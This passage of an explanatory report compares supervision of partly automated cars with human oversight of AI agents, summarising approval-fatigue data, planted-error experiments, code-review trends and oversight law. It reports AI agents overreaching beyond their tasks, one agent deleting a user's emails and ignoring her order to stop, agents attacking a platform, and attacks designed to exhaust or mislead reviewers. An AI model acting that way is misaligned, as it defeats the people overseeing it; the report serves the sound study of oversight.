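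The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had stopped the cruise control from braking. McGee accepted that he had been at fault but testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 percent. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The two compensation awards are Tesla's 33 percent share of about $129 million in total compensatory damages. McGee had already settled with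 the plaintiffs.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Several organizations, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Few cars had strong safeguards in 2019, but Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, so the technology was available.

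The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it counted the full $129 million, the existing award would already be under the limit.

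### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" because she thinks people often wrongly blame accidents with automated systems on a human who had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper of that name, Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

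She observes that control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, while law and the press tend to look for one person in charge. The operator is the easiest to identify, because the operator was present and took the last action that could have gone differently. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors, but the automation had also left them with a hard task and little practice at it.

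The usual argument for holding drivers personally liable is that it deters misuse. This argument is strong for deliberate acts but much weaker for lapses that people do not choose, such as a wandering mind or a slow reaction to an alarm. A driver can easily put a phone away, while an engineer may need years to build a monitor that detects phone use. Drivers also know best what their hands are doing, and they would have less reason to behave if the company paid for every crash.

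The Tempe crash supports Elish's argument about who gets punished, because Vasquez was the only person convicted even though Uber had made several of the decisions that left Herzberg unprotected. It gives less support to Elish's argument about the operator's limited control, since Vasquez had a brake pedal and an attentive operator would have had about 2.7 seconds to use it. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she bore too much of it compared with Uber.

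Deterrence did not work well at Uber either, where some operators used phones despite the risk of dismissal. Criminal liability is a heavier penalty than dismissal, but it applies only in the rare case when a glance away from the road ends in a crash, and in this case the sentence came more than five years after the crash. A certain and immediate response, such as the chime and video review that Uber later introduced, probably gives people more reason to look up than a remote chance of prosecution.

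Benavides shows that a jury can hold the driver liable without excusing the manufacturer. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee, which seems fair because he was searching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, but it still made Tesla pay. The case may not be typical, since it dates from 2021, is still on appeal and needed plaintiffs who were willing to go to trial.

Splitting the fault also weakens the company's incentive to prevent crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better attention monitor would cost a carmaker $100 million and prevent one crash with $129 million in damages. The monitor would be worth fitting, but a carmaker that expected to pay only a third of the damages would save only $43 million by fitting it. Punitive damages can make up the difference, which is one reason the size of the award matters beyond this case.

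Under Level 3, the worst moral crumple zone would arise if the car handed over control a second before impact and left the human as the legal driver. Regulation 157 guards against this by requiring the car to handle imminent collisions itself and to carry a recorder that shows how control passed between the system and the driver. The British immunity adds legal protection for the seconds in which a person is still working out what is happening. Users who never respond, for instance because they have fallen asleep, can still be prosecuted, and the threat of prosecution has a reasonable chance of deterring that.

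## What has been measured about people supervising AI agents

A driver supervises a partly automated car by watching it and stepping in. People can supervise AI agents the same way, but they can also approve each action before the agent takes it or review the work afterward. When an agent waits for approval, a slow supervisor delays the work but can still intervene, whereas an agent that runs without asking may delete a file before the person watching can react. Someone who reviews finished work is under less time pressure but cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

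Most of the evidence comes from agents that write software, and some from agents that operate a web browser. In experiments, people often miss errors that researchers have planted. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often people miss serious errors in real work.

### Approval rates in everyday use

The largest sets of usage data come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The company attributes these high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

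A high approval rate is almost useless for judging how often people miss dangerous requests, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user turns down 3 percent of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. The approval rate would be 96.9 percent if the user caught every dangerous request and 97.0 percent if the user caught none.

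Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work, and suggests that people examine plans more closely than individual requests. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one simply because they prefer another approach.

The 97 percent figure covers only the requests that still reached a person, and many users had already stopped approving actions one at a time. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had either turned off Claude Code's approval prompts at some point or told it not to ask again about a shell command (a text instruction to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

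Developers say they vary their scrutiny on purpose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said their decisions depended on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They also said they checked less when short of time. These are self-reports, so they may reflect what people intend to do more than what they usually do.

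### Experience and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

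Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. However, the most experienced users may have been different from the start. The data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the report's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would require more intervention, and some had probably just found the setting that turns off the prompts.

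The increase in interruptions is also hard to interpret because the rate is per turn, not per minute. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in a single turn, so there are more occasions to interrupt it. If experienced users' turns last more than 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, they interrupt less often per minute of agent work.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, although some of the corrections may have done so. People who often redirect an agent are evidently paying some attention, but they may still miss a rare destructive command.

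Most agent turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. People interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) had to watch constantly to catch errors as they happened, and one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

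Humans also seem to be less involved in more complex work. For agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of actions on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower.

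### Experiments on approving actions

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, an AI classifier, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most of them were recognizable as dangerous.

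Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The sample is large enough to put the detection rate for such testers between about 12 and 16 percent. Whether developers do equally badly at work is much less certain. The testers were not working on their own code, and a deleted database would have had no consequences for them. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also used the results to support making automatic review the default, so independent replication would be valuable. It did not report how often testers rejected harmless prompts, so nobody can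 tell whether they failed to recognize the danger or were generally reluctant to reject prompts.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. The 6.3 percent leaves out the harmful requests that users rejected, so it is not a miss rate. Users also chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm.

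Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review each one, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either other method. A human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

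Fewer, better-timed requests for confirmation may be easier to tolerate. *When Should Users Check?* proposes how to choose when an agent should stop and ask. In its 48-person experiment, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single one at the end. Their preference does not show that they caught more errors.

Experiments on interrupting a live agent are harder to find. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on manipulative web pages by themselves and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on eight more. Unlike most other studies, this one can compare how people supervise an agent with how the same people do the work themselves. But the participants watched a video they could pause, not a live agent, so the experiment cannot test whether someone would stop a real agent in time.

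### Experiments on checking finished work

In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions. For two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. For the last two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants had been warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

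Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but many of the extra checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's running total but ignored them. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

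In 35 cases, participants ran a test or asked a question that exposed the defect. In five of those, they did not recognize what the result meant, much like the drivers on Volvo's test track who looked at an obstacle and still hit it. In another four, they recognized the defect but did not fix it.

Most people who missed a defect did not realize it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier study, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

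Programming skill seemed to help, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the code, so the difference does not prove that working slowly helps people find more defects.

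Failure made participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how they had done. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

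These detection rates may be too high or too low for ordinary work. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. But one participant admitted trying less hard because little was at stake. Results also varied widely by defect, with participants fixing 75 percent of the defects in the refund task and only 8 percent in the hardest one.

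*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether explanations help people find an agent's errors. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

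The second study tested three ways of summarizing an agent's finished work. Participants identified 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each format, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly.

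The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the full record of the agent's steps. Another 12 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the original display for the other four. They were right 77 percent of the time with the new interface and 73 percent with the original. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that the difference came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the original display.

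When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few judgements, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in detection. The confidence result is still a reason not to treat users' confidence as evidence that an explanation works.

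Involving people earlier may not help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which users helped plan the agent's work and still did not learn when to trust it.

### Code review

Developers at software companies were checking each other's code long before agents arrived, so the companies' records allow a comparison over time. A developer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged into the main code.

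*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the company's total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

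The table shows how human review changed. The figures in the last column are approximate because they combine the change in each share with the 3.1-fold rise in volume.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by the end | Number of pull requests, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent | 1.7 times as many |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50 percent | About 50 percent | 3 times as many |
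| No human review | 11 percent | 32 percent | 9 times as many |
| Review by AI, with or without a human | 19 percent | 84 percent | 14 times as many |

The number of pull requests that got a written comment grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each reviewer seems to have done about as much detailed work as before, while the extra pull requests mostly got a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but there is no record of whether it did.

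Despite this, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The proportion of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the proportion that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. AI-written code may have been as good as human code, or the automatic reviewers may have caught defects that people no longer looked for. Human review may also never have prevented many reversals. Less reassuringly, people who examine less code may notice fewer of its defects and so have less reason to reverse it.

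He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Even if the reversal rate stayed constant, tripling the number of pull requests would triple the number of reversals. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

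Studies of many projects have reached different conclusions about whether people skip review of AI-written code, partly because the studies count differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated the rate separately for each project and found that in the median project, almost nothing was merged without review in any month, whether a human or an agent had written it. Both findings can be true if a few busy projects skip most reviews.

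Projects that skipped some reviews seemed to consider the risk. *3100 Opinions* found that in these projects, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. Between 8 and 14 percent of human-written changes went unreviewed, regardless of type. Even 25 percent is high for bug fixes, which change how the software behaves.

Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators"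 had review rates below 30 percent overall and about 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout. But their rate was only about 50 percent even in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole difference.

When people do review agents' code, they do not necessarily rush. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written ones, though they also merged faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of human review than human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size,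 author and month. They did not go through more rounds of review. More discussion may mean closer scrutiny, or only that unfamiliar code is harder to understand. These counts do not measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

### The volume of agent activity

A person cannot review everything when many agents work at once. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would take a person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and ten seconds is not enough to understand most files.

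### Miss rates for serious errors

The main gap in the evidence is how often supervisors miss rare, serious errors in real work. Researchers cannot measure this from approval logs alone, because a dangerous request that a supervisor missed is logged as an approval, just like a harmless one. They would have to examine the requests independently. To estimate the miss rate to within about ten percentage points, they would need roughly 100 dangerous requests. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, they would have to examine about a million. They could use an AI classifier to narrow the search, but they would then overlook any dangerous requests the classifier failed to flag.

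The change in Claude Code's default settings will make human approvals harder to study. Since August 2026, a classifier has reviewed most risky actions in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so data on approvals will increasingly come from people who chose to keep the prompts. There is little published evidence on how a person's ability to detect an agent's errors changes over months of use, or on people who interrupt agents during long runs.

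Software may be easier to supervise than other work, because a developer can run code to see whether it works. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' systems. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and the detection rates for short Python functions may not apply there.

A company could directly measure how often its developers miss dangerous requests by planting fake ones in their normal work, as Anthropic did with paid testers. The developers would be protecting their own projects, which would remove the main doubt about the 13.6 percent figure. The planted requests would have to be rare, or developers would start looking for them.

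## Which findings about drivers apply to AI agents

Until companies plant test requests in ordinary work, research on drivers and other human monitors remains some of the best evidence on how well people will supervise agents over time. The findings about rare faults probably apply to agents, but takeover times matter only when an agent acts without waiting for approval. Supervisors may also find it harder to understand what has gone wrong with an agent than with a car.

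### How the tasks differ

Approving an agent's actions in advance is a different job from watching it work, so the table treats them separately.

| Feature | Supervising a Level 2 car | Approving an agent's actions | Watching an agent that does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | Rare | Probably rare, but nobody has published a rate | The same |
| Time to respond | Seconds | As long as the reviewer wants | Anything from minutes to less than a second |
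| Can the system wait? | Only by stopping, which may create a hazard | Yes | Usually, once somebody tells it to |
| Can the person undo the damage? | No | There is none if the reviewer rejects the action | Sometimes, for example from a backup |
| Visibility of the error | Usually visible to someone watching the road | Sometimes hidden even from a careful reader | The same, with less time to look |
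| Skill needed | Ordinary driving | Sometimes as much as doing the task | The same |
| Systems per person | One | One or many | One or many |

### Rare faults and long watching

The tendency to miss rare targets should carry over to both ways of supervising an agent. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25 percent when threats were more frequent. Approving requests is a lot like baggage screening, because the reviewer examines one item after another and nearly always gives the same answer.

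Whether approvals get worse over a long session is less certain. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts reading mammograms mostly improved with time. One likely reason is that a mammogram, like an approval prompt, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The vigilance decrement therefore applies better to watching an agent's commands scroll past than to approving them one by one. Anthropic's testers did reject fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but that may only be because the testers who got that far were more often the ones who clicked through quickly.

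Complacency probably carries over strongly to supervising AI agents. In the gauge experiment, volunteers became complacent when they had other tasks, and people often use an agent so that they can do something else while it works.

### When response time matters

An approval step can hold an action indefinitely, so a reviewer who takes 25 seconds, or much longer, delays the work but causes no accident. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on this design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

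The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her situation was closer to a driver's, since she had to intervene while the system was already acting. The average takeover time in the driving experiments was 2.7 seconds, and an agent deleting 50 files a second would delete about 135 in that time. Nobody has shown that this average applies to agents, and a person reading email in another window may take much longer.

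Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a car on a motorway, although an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Some agent mistakes can also be undone. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would help people decide where to focus their attention.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that a chance to reconsider helps people who click too fast, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it did not help in more difficult searches. A short delay before an AI agent sends an email may therefore help a user who clicked too fast, but not one who misunderstood the email.

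### Errors that a careful reviewer cannot see

A driver who looks at a stopped lorry has most of the information needed to avoid it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. An agent might have good reason to open a customer list and good reason to email a supplier, yet leak the list by doing one after the other. A reviewer who sees only the email request would have to remember the earlier request to catch the leak.

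Prompts often leave out the effects of an action as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but the script could contain any code, so a user could read the whole prompt and still not know what the script would do. Like crash files, these reports include only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often review fails.

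People may also disagree about what counts as an error by an agent, whereas almost everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit a lorry. In Yan's experiment, seven of the simulated agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Among the people who reviewed each action individually, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35 percent allowed the agent to read private messages. Many people would welcome the call, so counting it as a missed error seems harsh.

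Supervising several agents at once makes it even harder to understand what each one is doing. A reviewer may get a request from an agent whose work they haven't followed for an hour, much as a Level 3 user may look up from a film and face unfamiliar traffic. Unlike the driver, the reviewer has time to catch up, but has to choose to use it.

Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's limits, whereas ordinary road hazards do not adapt to a driver's habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

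### A queue of 200 requests

A reviewer who gets 200 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each would spend 100 minutes a day reviewing. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see one every five working days on average, after more than eight hours of reading harmless ones. Reviewers may spend less than 30 seconds, since the people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each.

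Suppose an automatic filter sends the reviewer only the riskiest 5 percent of requests, or ten a day. The reviewer could check all ten in five minutes at the old pace, or spend ten minutes on each in the same total time as before. If the filter sends the reviewer 90 percent of the harmful requests, about one in 56 requests the reviewer sees is harmful, but the other 10 percent of harmful requests run without review.

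Filtering reduces harm only if the reviewer's improvement outweighs this loss. If the filter passes on a share *f* of harmful requests and the reviewer catches a share *D*₂ of those, the condition is

*f* × *D*₂ > *D*₁,

where *D*₁ is the share the reviewer would catch when seeing everything. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how *D*₂ might change. The table assumes a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5, for whom a wrong approval costs 100 times as much as a wrong rejection. Except in the last row, the reviewer sets the ideal threshold for the requests they see. There are 50 harmful requests in a year of 250 working days.

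| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests the filter passes on | Share of those the reviewer catches | Harmful requests that run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | 63 percent | 19 |
| Riskiest 5 percent, good filter | 90 percent | 93 percent | 8 |
| Riskiest 5 percent, poor filter | 50 percent | 90 percent | 28 |
| Riskiest 5 percent, good filter, but the reviewer is no more suspicious than before | 90 percent | 63 percent | 22 |

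Under these assumptions, the filter has to send the reviewer about 70 percent of harmful requests to do as well as reviewing everything. The reviewer's job may also get harder, because the remaining harmless requests are the ones that look dangerous. If sensitivity fell to 1.5, about 11 harmful requests would run with the good filter, which is still better than reviewing everything. But the reviewer would wrongly reject more than a third of the harmless requests they saw.

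Yan's study tested something close to this by having a model automatically approve eight harmless actions for one group and send the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. Participants blocked 54 percent of the overreach, compared with 60 percent in the group that reviewed every action, so a shorter queue did not make them stricter. However, seven of the 18 actions were overreach even without the filter, and the session lasted minutes, so there was little rarity or fatigue for the filter to reduce.

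*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how fatigue could strengthen the case for filtering. Turan assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the reviewer saw all 125 test actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer saw only 64 percent of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it needs a test with real people.

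### What could make supervision work better

Limits on what an agent can do are the best-supported measure, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however tired the reviewer is. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash when it cut its cars' test speed. But good limits are hard to set. Salerno and colleagues note that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task, and that agents by design look for another route when a user refuses a request. Protecting the data itself is therefore safer than blocking one command.

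Automated checks don't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did. But these checks also make mistakes. Yan built a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences and simulated a user who had banned each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, and Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

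Planted test errors have the longest record. Many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and immediately tell the screener whether the threat was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU rules require screeners who find too few to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport they studied, screeners found 88 percent of the planted threats. But screeners rated 34 percent of the images as having visible flaws or showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore score well partly because they can spot the tests, much as Autopilot drivers learned to satisfy the steering sensor.

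The evidence that planted errors improve detection is mixed. In two experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, each image went either to two people independently or to one person who also saw many planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. People who saw them found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from images without them. Planting targets can still be worthwhile when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

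For AI agents, the main benefit of planting requests may be measuring how often a reviewer catches them. Planting one a day in the queue of 200 would give a company 250 tests a year, enough to estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. The software would have to cancel the planted command if the reviewer approved it.

A second reviewer helps less than it seems to, because both reviewers can miss the same errors. Two people who each miss 40 percent of errors would together miss only 16 percent if their misses were unrelated, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. A second reviewer may help more if they have different knowledge or incentives from the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person approving an agent's work have the expertise to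 judge it and not benefit from its approval.

The case for strict shift limits is weaker than the rules suggest. EU rules require airport screeners to take a ten-minute break or switch tasks after 20 minutes of reviewing X-rays. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of baggage screeners at work. CASRA (2023), a Swiss center for security research, says the results suggest that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades. People who watch an agent live may need shorter sessions than people who approve its requests at their own pace.

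Auditing a random sample of approved actions would catch few rare errors directly. The example reviewer handles 50,000 requests a year, so a 5 percent sample would contain only two or three harmful ones. Audits are better at revealing common bad habits, such as approving everything within a second or, among Uber's operators, using a phone.

### Laws that rely on human oversight

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

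Ben Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect. For instance, London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but their overrides typically made outcomes worse. Checking a prediction can also be harder than making one, especially when an agency adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff.

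His other objection is that promising oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable and shifts the blame to the employee who uses it, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. Most of his evidence concerns algorithms that score people, such as defendants, so his pessimism may not fully apply to agents that write software, because a developer can test the software.

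*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act includes a requirement of the kind he criticizes. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stop it safely, and must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. An agent that writes ordinary software would not usually count as high-risk.

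Making supervisors aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for the problem between providers and the organizations that use their systems. A provider can design a clear warning, but the employer decides whether a reviewer gets 20 cases a day or 200. Data Protection Report (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Article 14 would be much more effective if those standards required measuring how often reviewers detect errors.

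Defenders of human review can reply that even poor review can be useful. A reviewer who caught only 14 percent of harmful requests, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, would stop seven of the 50 in the example each year. Each one stopped would take about 60 hours of reviewing, which is worthwhile if it prevents the deletion of a customer database. Green himself acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also says that review can improve, for example by having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. People may also give their agent clearer instructions if they expect a colleague to look at its work, although there is little direct evidence of this.

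This reply is sound only when review is added to other safeguards rather than replacing them. An automatic check that blocks 89 percent of harmful requests lets through five or six of the 50. Adding the weak reviewer would stop perhaps one more, if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the check's. A company that dropped the automatic check because a person was already reviewing everything would let through 43. Uber did something similar when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the operator.
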